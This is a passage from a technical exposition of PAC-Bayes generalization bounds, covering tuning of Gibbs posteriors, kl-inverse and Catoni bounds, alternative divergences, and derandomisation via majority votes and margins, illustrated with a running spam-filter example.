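Randomising improves the guarantee here but doesn't necessarily give better filters. The draws come from the same 100,000 filters as the single filter, which might be better or worse than the average draw. The learner also can't compute both certificates at δ = 0.05 and report the smaller one at the same confidence. Splitting δ between them is safe and raises each certificate by about 0.002.

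Fine-tuning the posterior's weights barely improves the certificate. If the other 900,000 filters had an error rate of 0.06, the best Gibbs distribution would put about a quarter of its weight on them, but the certificate would fall only from 0.134 to 0.133.

### Fixing the trade-off in advance

The multiple minima arise because the divergence sits under a square root. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, avoids this with a bound that, for a β fixed before the data arrive, depends on Q only through l̂(Q,S) + D(Q‖P)/β. Writing out the definition of Q_β gives

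l̂(Q,S) + D(Q‖P)/β = −(1/β) ln E_{c∼P}[ e^(−β·l̂(c,S)) ] + D(Q‖Q_β)/β

Only the last term depends on Q, and it is zero exactly when Q = Q_β. The Gibbs distribution with the user's fixed β is therefore the unique minimiser, in continuous classes as well as finite ones. For any other posterior, the last term is the amount by which the sum exceeds its minimum. Catoni considers keeping only the lowest-loss part of a Gibbs distribution. If half the weight is kept, D(Q‖Q_β) is at most ln 2 nats, which raises the sum by at most 0.0014 at β = 505.

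However, the best β depends on the data. Catoni therefore takes a union bound over values of β that are powers of a fixed number α > 1, giving the k-th power a share 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) of δ. With α = 2, choosing β = 512 adds ln 110 ≈ 4.7 nats to ln(1/δ). *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) gives a stronger version that holds for all values of the trade-off parameter simultaneously, with a small additional logarithmic term. The learner can then alternate between updating the posterior and updating the trade-off parameter (*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, 2024).

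A poor choice of β loosens the certificate and, as Alquier stresses, also worsens the predictions, because β determines the Gibbs posterior. If the bound is loose, the β that minimises it is unlikely to perform well in practice.

### Alternating between the posterior and the trade-off

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, made this kind of alternation practical. With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound holds for all posteriors and all λ between 0 and 2:

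l(Q) ≤ l̂(Q,S)/(1 − λ/2) + ( D(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / ( λ(1 − λ/2)m )

For a fixed λ, the best posterior is the Gibbs distribution with β = λm. For a fixed posterior, the best λ is

λ = 2 / ( 1 + √( 1 + 2m·l̂(Q,S)/(D(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) ) )

Each update lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged. In the million-candidate example, the procedure settles at λ ≈ 0.45 with a certificate of 0.092. The posterior is still essentially uniform over the good filters, so the improvement on 0.134 comes from using a bound that is tighter for low error rates.

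The bound is convex in Q for fixed λ and in λ for fixed Q, but not in both together, so alternating between them could still stop at a poor local minimum. Thiemann and colleagues give conditions under which the bound, with the optimal Q substituted for each λ, is strongly quasiconvex in λ, with one minimum and no other stationary point. For a finite class with a uniform prior, this holds if few models are mediocre, meaning neither almost as good as the best nor clearly worse. With 100 models, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the condition allows at most eight models with training errors between 0.002 and 0.23 above the lowest.

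That condition is demanding, but the bound behaved much better in experiments. On eight standard datasets, the theory could guarantee a single minimum only for classes of between 23 and 160 models on average, yet the curve was convex in every case the team tested. To get two local minima, they had to construct an artificial case with 200 examples, δ = 0.25, one model with zero training error and about 2.7 million models with an error of 0.1. As with the two spam filters, one option fits the data better while the other has a much larger share of the prior.

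The experiments also tested whether minimising a bound could replace cross-validation, which tunes a learner by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The team trained many weak support vector machines (a standard type of classifier) on small random subsets, often with only one more example than there were input features. They measured each machine's error on the examples left out of its training subset, then chose the machines' weights by minimising the bound. A weighted vote of these machines was about as accurate as a single machine tuned by cross-validation on all the training data, and took much less computing time. Drawing a machine at random according to the weights was only slightly less accurate than the vote.

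### When the class is too large to enumerate

With a few hundred models, computing Q_β means adding up a few hundred terms. For a neural network it means integrating over every setting of the weights. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, use a formula from statistical physics that replaces this integral with a series of training errors:

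D(Q_β‖P) = ∫₀^β ( l̂(Q_γ,S) − l̂(Q_β,S) ) dγ

If we plot the training risk of Q_γ against γ, the divergence is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its height at β. The curve never rises, and if it falls early, the area is small and the certificate is good. How early it falls distinguishes learning from memorisation, even when both end with a low training error. For a network trained to sort 8,000 handwritten digits into two classes, the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 by β = 500. With random labels it fell much more slowly, although it eventually reached about 0.1.

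Computing the area requires samples from each Q_γ, and no practical method draws them exactly. Maurer and colleagues approximate them with Langevin Monte Carlo, which adds random noise to gradient descent. To make the theory's error limits useful for their smallest network, with 392,500 weights, they would need step sizes of around 10^(−7), which is impractical. They instead rescale the area so that the bound for random labels is 0.5 or just above, and use the same factor for the true labels. The resulting bounds were correct and close to the test error in every case they tried. However, these bounds are not certificates, because they depend on the assumption that the sampling error affects both sets of labels in the same proportion.

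### Overfitting with too small a penalty

Many learning rules weigh training error against divergence without minimising a valid bound. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, determine how badly one such family can do as the sample grows. The rule chooses the posterior that minimises

m·H(l̂(Q,S)) + w·D(Q‖P)

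subject to a training risk of at most 1/2. Here H is the binary entropy, which measures how many bits per example it takes to record which labels the model gets wrong. For this rule the divergence is also in bits. The penalty weight w, which the paper writes as λ, sets the price of divergence.

The comparison is with some posterior Q* that has a true risk of L* and a divergence of at most 10 bits. For w up to 1, the worst-case limit of the learner's expected true risk, over all priors and data distributions, is exactly 1 − 2^(−H(L*)/w). A more complicated formula covers larger constants. For L* = 0.10 the limits are:

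| Penalty weight w | Worst-case limit of the true risk |
|---|---|
| shrinking to 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.478 |
| 1 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.122 |
| proportional to √m | 0.10 |
| growing faster than m | 0.5 |

The paper calls the behaviour at w = 1 and w = 5 "tempered" overfitting because more data never brings the risk down to 0.10 in the worst case, but the learner still does better than guessing. The risk converges to L* if w grows without limit, but more slowly than m/log m. The best choice of w is about √(m/(D(Q*‖P) + log m)).

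A simple construction explains the figure for w = 1. The prior covers one good model with an error rate of 0.10 and an infinite list of independent models with an error rate of 0.27. Each model on the list fits all m examples with probability 0.73^m, so the learner must look through about 0.73^(−m) of them to find a perfect fit, and identifying that model takes about 0.454m bits. Encoding the good model's mistakes takes 0.469m bits, so the rule selects the model that fits perfectly by chance. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) had used this construction to obtain the same limits for rules that select a single model from a countable class. The 2026 paper extends them to continuous priors and randomly drawn predictors.

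The case w = 1 corresponds to a standard Bayesian procedure, which assumes that a model drawn from the prior produces the labels and that noise flips each label with the same probability. The procedure estimates this probability from the data and then computes the posterior. The noise assumption fails in the worst case because the good model's mistakes need not be random flips.

The solution is again a Gibbs distribution, with β = (m/w)·ln((1 − l̂(Q,S))/l̂(Q,S)). For a training risk of 0.05 and w = 1, β is 2,944 with 1,000 examples and 294,000 with 100,000. McAllester's formula, with a divergence of 20 nats and δ = 0.05, gives 505 and 5,400 for the same sample sizes. Its β grows roughly as √m, as does the β produced by the best w.

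More than one β can satisfy Zhu and colleagues' equation. They state that only one can, arguing that two decreasing curves must cross exactly once, but such curves can cross more often. If the complicated spam filter from earlier had a prior weight of 10^(−130), β ≈ 1,386 and β ≈ 2,944 would both satisfy the equation for w = 1 and 1,000 examples. This does not affect the limits in the table, which concern the overall minimum.

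Minimising McAllester's bound avoids this kind of overfitting. The chosen posterior's certificate is no larger than Q*'s certificate, which approaches L* as m grows. Zhu and colleagues prove that the full Bayesian posterior, which averages over possible noise levels instead of estimating one, has a worst case at least as bad as the one in the table. They leave open whether a penalty weight that grows with m makes its risk converge to L*.

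## Tighter forms of the bound

A better way of comparing training risk with true risk tightens McAllester's bound without changing the prior, the posterior or the sample. In the running example of 1,000 emails, with a training risk of 0.05, a divergence of 20 nats and δ = 0.05, this comparison lowers the certificate from 0.176 to 0.117.

### One recipe for many bounds

In 2009 Pascal Germain and colleagues showed that a single theorem yields most of the known bounds. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, restate it in a general form. The user picks a convex function f(q,p) that measures how far a training risk q is from a true risk p. Let I(m) be an upper limit on the mean, over samples, of e^(m·f(l̂(c,S), l(c))) for any model c fixed in advance. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all posteriors Q simultaneously:

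f( l̂(Q,S), l(Q) ) ≤ ( D(Q‖P) + ln I(m) + ln(1/δ) ) / m

The proof is McAllester's with m·f in place of (2m − 1)Δ². Because f is convex, Jensen's inequality extends the result to the two average risks. The last step is to solve for l(Q).

Choosing f(q,p) = ((2m − 1)/m)(p − q)² and I(m) = 4m gives the 2003 bound, with ln 4m in place of ln m + 2. The weakness of this choice is that it treats a gap of 0.05 between the true and observed error rates the same way wherever it occurs, even though such a gap is much less likely to arise by luck when the true error rate is near zero. A filter with a true error rate of 0.50 has a chance of just under 1 in 1,000 of making 450 or fewer errors on 1,000 emails, while a filter with a true error rate of 0.05 has a chance of about 5 × 10^(−23) of making none.

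### The Bernoulli-KL form

John Langford and Matthias Seeger used a function that takes this into account, the KL divergence between two biased coins:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

The recipe then needs a limit on the mean of e^(m·kl), which Maurer supplied. Suppose the loss is 0 or 1 and the model's true error rate is p. The model makes k errors with probability C(m,k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(m−k), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of m. When we multiply this by e^(m·kl(k/m‖p)), p cancels, and the mean is

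Σ C(m,k)·(k/m)^k·(1 − k/m)^(m−k), summed over k from 0 to m

The mean is therefore the same for every model, apart from those that are always right or always wrong. Maurer used Stirling's formula to show that it lies between √m and 2√m for m ≥ 8. With 1,000 examples it is about 40. Losses between 0 and 1 obey the same upper limit, because replacing each loss with a coin flip of the same mean can only raise the mean of a convex function. With I(m) = 2√m, the recipe gives

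kl( l̂(Q,S) ‖ l(Q) ) ≤ ( D(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m

The older version had ln(2m) in the numerator and m − 1 in the denominator. Maurer measures the improvement by the failure probability. With 10,000 examples, if the old version guarantees a limit with a failure probability of 1/100, the new one guarantees the same limit with a failure probability below 1/10,000. Maurer left open whether the remaining logarithm is necessary, but removing it would take a quite different proof because of the lower limit of √m.

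### Computing the kl inverse

To turn this inequality into a certificate, we need the kl inverse, which is the largest p for which kl(l̂(Q,S)‖p) is at most the right-hand side. It has no simple formula in general, but kl(q‖p) increases with p when p ≥ q, so we can compute it numerically by bisection.

In the running example, the divergence can be at most (20 + 7.14)/1,000 ≈ 0.0271. The divergence from 0.05 is 0.0167 at p = 0.10 and 0.0323 at p = 0.125, so the largest allowed p lies between these values. Repeatedly halving the interval gives p ≈ 0.117.

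Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², avoids the search and gives back a square-root bound:

l(Q) ≤ l̂(Q,S) + √( (D(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) )

This version gave 0.166 in the earlier comparison of formulas. Most of the improvement on McAllester's 0.176 therefore comes from skipping Pinsker's inequality, not from Maurer's smaller constant. Pinsker's inequality loosens the bound only slightly when error rates are near one half. At a training risk of 0.40, the bound is 0.516 with or without it.

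Any bound that follows from the kl form holds on every sample where the kl form holds. A learner can therefore use a simpler relaxation to search for a posterior and the kl inverse to certify the result, without splitting δ between the two bounds.

### Why low training error helps

The kl form is tighter at low error rates because the training error is less noisy there. With 1,000 examples, the training error has a standard deviation of 0.016 when the model's true error rate is 0.50, but only 0.003 when it is 0.01. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound because it in effect applies the noise level of a 0.50 error rate to every model.

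The difference is largest when the training error is zero. Then kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p), so a budget of b gives a certificate of 1 − e^(−b), which is slightly less than b. With a divergence of 20 nats and 1,000 examples, the certificate is 0.027, compared with 0.126 from McAllester's bound.

For other training risks, *More PAC-Bayes bounds* derives a simple relaxation of the kl form:

l(Q) ≤ l̂(Q,S) + b + √( 2·l̂(Q,S)·b )

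If the divergence stays fixed, b shrinks like 1/m and the square-root term like 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. The square-root term is zero when the training risk is zero, so the bound then shrinks at the faster rate. The term is smaller than b whenever the training risk is below b/2, which is about 14 errors in 1,000 in the example.

Suppose the sample grows from 1,000 to 10,000 and the divergence stays at 20 nats. At a training risk of 0.05, the gap between the kl inverse and the training risk falls from 0.067 to 0.018. At a training risk of zero, the gap falls from 0.027 to 0.0028, almost a tenfold improvement. In practice the divergence usually grows with the sample, so the gain is smaller.

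### Catoni's bound

Catoni's 2007 bound fits the same recipe. For a β that the user fixes in advance, let

f(q,p) = −ln( 1 − p(1 − e^(−β/m)) ) − (β/m)·q

For losses of 0 or 1, the mean of e^(m·f) is exactly 1, so ln I(m) is zero and the bound has no logarithm of m:

l(Q) ≤ ( 1 − exp( −(β·l̂(Q,S) + D(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/m ) ) / ( 1 − e^(−β/m) )

In the running example, β = 861 gives a certificate of 0.111, which is better than the kl inverse. The value from McAllester's formula, β = 505, gives 0.119, and β = 100 gives 0.290. The smallest of these is valid only if the user chose its β beforehand. (The figure of 0.111 is also the least that any choice of f could give for this training risk and divergence, as Foong and colleagues show.)

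The stronger version in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, which covers all β simultaneously, follows from the kl form. For given q and p, kl(q‖p) is the maximum of Catoni's f over β, so an upper bound on kl bounds f for every β at once. The result is Catoni's formula with ln(2√m/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). Minimising it over β gives exactly the kl inverse. In the example, the minimum is at β ≈ 926, where the certificate is again 0.117. The extra ln(2√m) ≈ 4.1 nats comes from allowing β to be chosen after seeing the data. The equivalence also shows that the posterior with the best kl certificate is a Gibbs distribution whose β depends on the sample.

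A fixed β works well if the user can roughly predict the training risk and divergence. Foong and colleagues give a case where these vary too much between samples, and the kl form is tighter on average than Catoni's bound with any single β. In their example, a sample of 30 examples is equally likely to produce a training risk of 0.30 with a divergence of 1 nat or a training risk of 0.40 with a divergence of 50 nats.

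| Form of the bound | Training risk 0.05 | Training risk 0 |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester (2003) | 0.176 | 0.126 |
| kl form with Pinsker's inequality | 0.166 | 0.116 |
| Thiemann and colleagues, best λ | 0.136 | 0.054 |
| Relaxation from *More PAC-Bayes bounds* | 0.129 | 0.027 |
| Catoni, β = 505 fixed in advance | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| kl inverse, or Catoni for all β at once | 0.117 | 0.027 |

All the certificates use 1,000 examples, a divergence of 20 nats and δ = 0.05.

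### Unbounded losses and growing samples

These forms all assume a loss between 0 and 1. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists common losses with no upper limit, including squared error, absolute error and cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving the right label a low probability. For such losses the paper uses a 2016 bound by Alquier and colleagues:

l(Q) ≤ l̂(Q,S) + ( D(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ(λ,m) ) / λ

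Here Ψ(λ,m) is the logarithm of the mean of e^(λ(l(c) − l̂(c,S))) over samples and over models drawn from the prior. The user must fix λ in advance and find an upper limit for Ψ. The 2026 paper bounds Ψ by assuming that each model has a bounded loss, even if no single limit covers all models. Linear regression with bounded inputs and outputs is an example, since larger weights allow larger errors.

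Another option is to assume that the loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which means that large deviations from its mean are no more likely than for a bell curve with standard deviation σ. As with Catoni's β, the best λ depends on the data, here through D(Q‖P). *More PAC-Bayes bounds* points out that two earlier papers substituted the best λ without paying for the choice. Its own solution is to round the divergence up to a whole number k. For each k from 1 to m, the best λ is a constant that the user could have computed beforehand. A union bound over these m values costs ln m, and the rounding costs at most one more nat. For D(Q‖P) ≤ m, this gives

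l(Q) ≤ l̂(Q,S) + σ·√( 2(D(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 1) / m )

For a model that predicts delivery times, with σ = 3 minutes and the other numbers as before, the allowance is about 0.75 minutes. A loss between 0 and 1 has σ of at most 1/2, so the formula also applies to the spam example, where it gives 0.174. The sub-Gaussian bound is thus no looser than McAllester's version, but it is looser than the kl form at low error rates.

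The same technique works for losses with heavier tails if the user knows a limit on the mean squared loss. For 1,000 examples, the logarithmic term is then 24.5 nats instead of 7.9. However, the user can't confirm that limit from the sample, which can easily miss rare, very large losses.

The bounds above hold for a sample size fixed in advance. If a user keeps collecting emails until the certificate looks good enough, each new look at the data is another chance for the bound to fail. A union bound solves this by giving sample size m a share 6δ/(π²m²) of the failure probability, which adds 14.3 nats for 1,000 examples. For the kl form, a result that *More PAC-Bayes bounds* credits to Jang and colleagues (2023) avoids this increase. Replacing 2√m with √(π(m + 1)) makes the bound valid at all sample sizes simultaneously, and the new term is slightly smaller for 1,000 examples.

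### Moving probability instead of reweighting it

The KL divergence becomes infinite when P excludes a model that Q uses, and it does not account for how similar two models are. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance r apart, it equals r²/(2σ²), so halving σ quadruples the penalty even though the centres are no farther apart.

Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026), in *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace it with an optimal transport distance T(Q,P), the lowest total cost of moving the probability in P to where Q has it. The user chooses the cost of moving from one model to another. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound is

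l(Q) ≤ l̂(Q,S) + √( C·T(Q,P) + ln(m/δ)/(2(m − 1)) )

The bound stays finite even if P puts all its weight on one model and Q puts all its weight on another. But it requires similar models to have similar gaps. On almost every sample, the squared gaps Δ² of any two models must differ by at most C times the transport cost between them. The user has to prove this for each learning problem, and C must shrink as m grows for the allowance to fall to zero.

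For linear regression with bounded inputs, outputs and weights, Beck and colleagues show that C falls like 1/m. For classification, they derive C from the VC dimension divided by m, with an unspecified constant. This brings back a complexity measure for the whole class, which PAC-Bayes bounds were meant to avoid. For a large neural network, the VC dimension can easily exceed the number of examples.

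One of their experiments used a linear classifier on top of a fixed neural network to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. They trained the centre of the prior on separate data and moved the centre of the posterior in a straight line towards a classifier trained on the main sample. The KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, whereas the standard transport distances grow in proportion to the distance itself. The KL bound was tighter for the first 80% of the way, and the transport bounds were tighter after that. In a regression experiment, the KL bound was better for wide distributions and worse for narrow ones.

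### Chi-squared and Rényi divergences

Other divergences allow weaker assumptions about the loss. The chi-squared divergence χ²(Q‖P) is the mean of (Q(c)/P(c))² under P, minus 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a change of measure that needs only a mean square under P, not an exponential:

E_Q[Δ] ≤ √( (1 + χ²(Q‖P)) · E_P[Δ²] )

This works for losses with finite variance, but Markov's inequality then puts 1/δ in the bound instead of ln(1/δ), and the χ² divergence can be enormous. For the earlier pair of bell curves with unit variance and a KL divergence of 20 nats, 1 + χ² is e^40, or about 2 × 10^17.

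More recent work combines these divergences with the data processing inequality, by which discarding information can't increase a divergence. Two distributions each assign a probability to an event, such as a selected model having a gap above 0.1. These two probabilities define two Bernoulli distributions, and the divergence between them is at most the divergence between the original distributions. Solving this inequality for the event's probability under one distribution bounds it in terms of its probability under the other and the original divergence.

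Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, apply this to finite classes with losses between 0 and 1. Their Rényi version, which has a parameter α > 1, holds for every model c simultaneously:

kl( l̂(c,S) ‖ l(c) ) ≤ ( ln(1/P_min) + (α/(α − 1))·ln(1/δ) ) / m

P_min is the smallest prior weight of any model. With a uniform prior and α going to infinity, Guan and colleagues' bound becomes the kl version of the Occam bound, without the ln(2√m) that the PAC-Bayes bound adds for a single model. The union bound gives the same result directly and is tighter for a non-uniform prior, because it uses each model's own weight. Guan and colleagues' bound also does not get tighter when the posterior is spread over many good models. Their chi-squared version has 2 ln(1/δ) in place of the α term. At their δ of 0.025, it is tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound for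 a single model once m exceeds 400.

In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) extend the method to many more divergences. They prove that, given the divergence between two distributions and an event's probability under one of them, the method gives the best possible limit on its probability under the other. But their PAC-Bayes bound for sub-Gaussian losses can't hold in general. Suppose a billion filters independently label 1,000 emails by tossing a coin, and the learner picks the one with the fewest errors. That filter will typically have a training error of about 0.405 and a true error of 0.5, a gap of 0.095. With the chi-squared divergence and δ = 0.05, the published bound on the gap is only 0.088, which is too small. The Occam bound is 0.109.

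The formula also measures divergence from the learner's average output over all possible samples. That average depends on the unknown data distribution, so even a corrected version of the formula would not directly yield a certificate. Liu and colleagues say that the tightness of their bounds for practical algorithms needs more numerical study.

### Comparing less information

Discarding information can also reduce the KL penalty. In many neural networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged, but a divergence between distributions over weights still depends on such changes. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) instead compares P and Q after mapping the weights to a space that ignores some of these differences. By the data processing inequality, this mapping cannot increase the divergence. The approach also extends to chi-squared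 and transport penalties, but the new divergence is generally harder to compute.

Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, split the sample into blocks and, for each block, consider the distribution of the learner's output given that block alone, averaged over the other data. This helps with deterministic learners that output real numbers, for which the ordinary divergence from any fixed prior is typically infinite.

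Their example is a learner that estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 by averaging m observations. The average is still uncertain given a single observation, so its divergence from a suitable prior is finite. The expected divergences add up to only about half a nat for 1,000 blocks of one observation each, with a prior centred on the true mean with variance 1/1,000.

That prior uses the mean that the learner is trying to estimate, so computing the bound requires some knowledge of the data distribution. The bound also limits only the average gap over repeated samples. Frey and colleagues prove that no general version that holds with probability 1 − δ can keep a comparably fast rate while growing only with ln(1/δ) as δ shrinks.

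## Guarantees for a single fixed predictor

A PAC-Bayes certificate bounds l(Q), the error rate of a predictor that draws a fresh model from Q for every email. Most deployed systems use one fixed model, which may be much worse than the average under Q. If the certificate is 0.117, Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most a quarter of Q's weight is on filters with error rates of 0.468 or more. Derandomisation turns the guarantee for the stochastic predictor into one for a single fixed predictor.

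The simplest way to get a guarantee for a single predictor is to put all of Q's weight on it. This suits models with short descriptions, such as compressed language models, but the divergence between Q and the prior is infinite if the prior is continuous. The other methods keep Q spread out, and each has its own drawback.

### Majority votes and the factor of two

A weighted majority vote is a fixed predictor, although running it requires all the models. Let W be the total weight of the models that err on a new example. Its mean is l(Q). The vote can err only if W is at least 1/2, so by Markov's inequality

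Pr(vote errs) ≤ Pr(W ≥ 1/2) ≤ 2·l(Q)

In the running example with 1,000 emails, the kl certificate of 0.117 becomes 0.234 for the vote. In the worst case, the vote's error rate is nearly twice l(Q). Suppose 51 of 101 equally weighted filters misclassify each email in a given 10% of the emails, and no filter errs on the rest. The vote's error rate is then 0.10, while l(Q) is 0.0505.

In practice, a vote usually does better than a random draw because the models' errors partly cancel. The factor-of-two bound doesn't account for this, because l(Q) doesn't depend on whether the models err on the same examples. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the tandem loss T, the probability that two models drawn independently from Q both err on a new example. T is the mean of W², so applying Markov's inequality to W² shows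 that the vote's error rate is at most 4T.

If ten filters each err on a different tenth of emails, l(Q) is 0.1 and T is 0.01. The factor-of-two bound on the vote's error is then 0.2 and the tandem bound is 0.04, although the vote never errs. If all the filters are identical, T equals l(Q) and the tandem bound is twice the factor-of-two bound. With two possible labels, the tandem bound is smaller exactly when two drawn models disagree more often than a single drawn model errs.

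Masegosa and colleagues compute a certificate by applying a PAC-Bayes bound to pairs of models, which doubles the divergence. Suppose that in the running example two drawn filters are both wrong on 0.5% of the training emails. With 1,000 emails, the kl version of their bound gives 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.234 from the factor of two. With 10,000 emails and the same divergence, their bound gives 0.062, while the factor of two gives 0.136.

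An older alternative, the C-bound, uses the variance of W. If l(Q) is below 1/2, the vote's error rate is at most

( T − l(Q)² ) / ( T − l(Q) + 1/4 )

With exact values of T and l(Q), the C-bound is never worse than 4T, and it gives zero for the ten filters. But *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) explains that the C-bound is impractical to estimate and optimise because both quantities also appear in its denominator. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) develops a PAC-Bayes theorem that bounds the whole expression directly instead of combining two separate estimates. However, Masegosa and colleagues cite experiments on random forests, which are votes of many decision trees, where the factor-of-two bound usually gave a tighter certificate than the C-bounds.

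The choice of bound also affects the weights. In Masegosa and colleagues' own experiments, minimising the factor-of-two bound concentrated the weight on a few of the best trees and typically made the forest less accurate on new data, while minimising the tandem bound typically did not.

These results partly answer McAllester's open question about a better guarantee for averaging. With 10,000 emails, the certificate is 0.062 for the vote and 0.068 for a random draw. No bound can give the vote a lower certificate for every posterior, because a vote is sometimes worse than a random draw, as with the 101 filters. For large samples, the tandem bound on the vote is lower than the bound for a random draw when 4T is below l(Q). If many models have the same error rate and err independently, this condition requires an error rate below 1/4.

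### Margins and Gaussian noise

For linear classifiers, the vote can be the original classifier. A linear classifier has a weight vector w and labels an example with features x as +1 or −1, according to the sign of w·x. Let w have length 1 and x have length at most 1. The margin on an example with true label y is y(w·x), which is positive when the classifier is right. When the margin is large, small changes to w don't change the predicted label.

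Langford and Shawe-Taylor, in *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, used this robustness to build a stochastic classifier with a small divergence. Jin and Wang, in *Dimensionality Dependent PAC-Bayes Margin Bound*, describe a simplified version. The prior is a standard normal distribution over weight vectors, and the posterior is the same distribution centred on μw, for some μ > 0, so the divergence is μ²/2. If x has length 1, the noise adds a standard normal number to the score μ(w·x). A noisy classifier therefore errs on an example with margin γ with probability Φ̄(μγ), the chance that a standard normal number exceeds μγ. Because the noise is symmetric, a vote over all the noisy classifiers always agrees with w. The factor of two then gives

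l(w) ≤ 2·l(Q)

Suppose a spam filter has a margin of at least 0.25 on each of 10,000 training emails. With μ = 13, the divergence is 84.5 nats and the noisy filter's training risk is at most 0.0006. At δ = 0.05, the kl inverse is 0.0115, so the certificate for the filter itself is twice that, 0.023. The user can choose μ after seeing the data.

Jin and Wang lower the divergence further when the number of features d is finite. Only the direction of a weight vector affects its predictions, so they ignore its length, which reduces μ²/2 to (d/2) ln(1 + μ²/d). With 20 features and a μ of about 16, the filter's certificate falls from 0.023 to 0.007. On eight datasets with more than 2,000 examples, their bound was much tighter than the version with μ²/2. On seven of those, it also closely followed the test error as they varied the classifier's complexity. On four datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples,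 neither bound was useful in practice.

### McAllester's simplified margin bound

The factor of two makes the bound loose when the classifier makes many training errors. If w misclassifies 10% of the training emails by a wide margin, the certificate can't fall much below 0.20, even with unlimited data. Langford and Shawe-Taylor's second bound avoids the doubling, but the user had to optimise it numerically. McAllester's other 2003 paper, *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds*, solved this optimisation to obtain an explicit formula.

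The argument splits the margin in half. Let l̂_γ be the share of training examples with a margin below γ, and choose μ² = (8/γ²) ln(mγ²/4). The noise then shifts a score by more than μγ/2 in a given direction with probability at most 4/(mγ²). On the training data, the noisy classifier's margin is therefore below μγ/2 at most l̂_γ + 4/(mγ²) of the time. A PAC-Bayes bound limits how often the noisy margin falls below μγ/2 on new data. If w errs on a new example, the noisy margin is also below μγ/2 unless the noise shifts it by more than that amount, so the bound on w's error rate includes another 4/(mγ²).

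Biggs and Guedj (2021), in *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes*, state McAllester's result as

l(w) ≤ l̂_γ + 8/(mγ²) + 2√( 2( l̂_γ/(mγ²) + 4/(m²γ⁴) )·ln(mγ²/4) ) + O( √( (ln m + ln(1/δ))/m ) )

The 8/(mγ²) comes from the two allowances for noise, and the first square root comes from the PAC-Bayes bound. That bound should also contribute a term proportional to ln(mγ²/4)/(mγ²), which seems to be missing from the formula. Biggs and Guedj do include a term of that size when they summarise how the bound scales.

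The O(…) hides an unstated constant, so the formula shows how the risk depends on the margin but can't produce a certificate. Biggs and Guedj prove a similar bound with explicit constants. If every training example has a margin of at least γ, it becomes

l(w) ≤ ( 8 ln m/γ² + ln(1/δ) ) / m

For the filter with margins of 0.25, this is 0.118, about five times the certificate from the factor of two. Only the constants can be improved, because Grønlund and colleagues showed in 2020 that the risk can be as large as a constant times ln m/(mγ²).

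Margin bounds for neural networks are harder to obtain because each layer can amplify the noise from earlier ones. Biggs and Guedj's bound for deep networks includes a product of the layers' norms, and they say it shares the shortcomings of earlier bounds of this type. They also have a bound for networks with one hidden layer, and they tested its complexity measure on handwritten digits. The measure correctly predicted how the gap between training and test error changed with training set size, but when they varied the network's width, it predicted the wrong direction of change about 90% of the time.

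### Drawing one model and keeping it

A learner can also draw a single model c from Q and keep it. A disintegrated bound gives a guarantee for that model by replacing the divergence, which is an average of ln(Q(c)/P(c)), with the value of this log ratio at c. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, present a general theorem of this kind from 2020. Its kl form is

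kl( l̂(c,S) ‖ l(c) ) ≤ ( ln(Q(c)/P(c)) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m

The proof is shorter than McAllester's. Multiplying e^(m·kl) by P(c)/Q(c) and averaging over draws from Q cancels the weights of Q. This leaves an average under P, which Maurer's estimate bounds by 2√m. Applying Markov's inequality once completes the proof.

The probability 1 − δ now applies to the sample and the draw together. With δ = 0.05, the bound fails for at most 5% of all combinations of sample and draw, but it could fail for at least half the draws on as many as 10% of samples.

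The user must also fix in advance the rule that assigns a posterior to each sample, so they can't compare many posteriors and report the best certificate. Redrawing the predictor until the certificate looks good is also invalid, unless the user divides δ by the number of draws.

The certificate for a single drawn predictor is about as tight as the one for the stochastic predictor. In the running example, suppose the prior and posterior are normal distributions with variance 1 in every direction and centres 6.3 apart. The log ratio then has a mean of 20 nats and a standard deviation of 6.3. If the drawn filter has a training error of 0.05, its certificate is 0.107 when the log ratio is one standard deviation below the mean and 0.127 when it is one above, compared with 0.117 for the stochastic predictor.

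### The posterior mean

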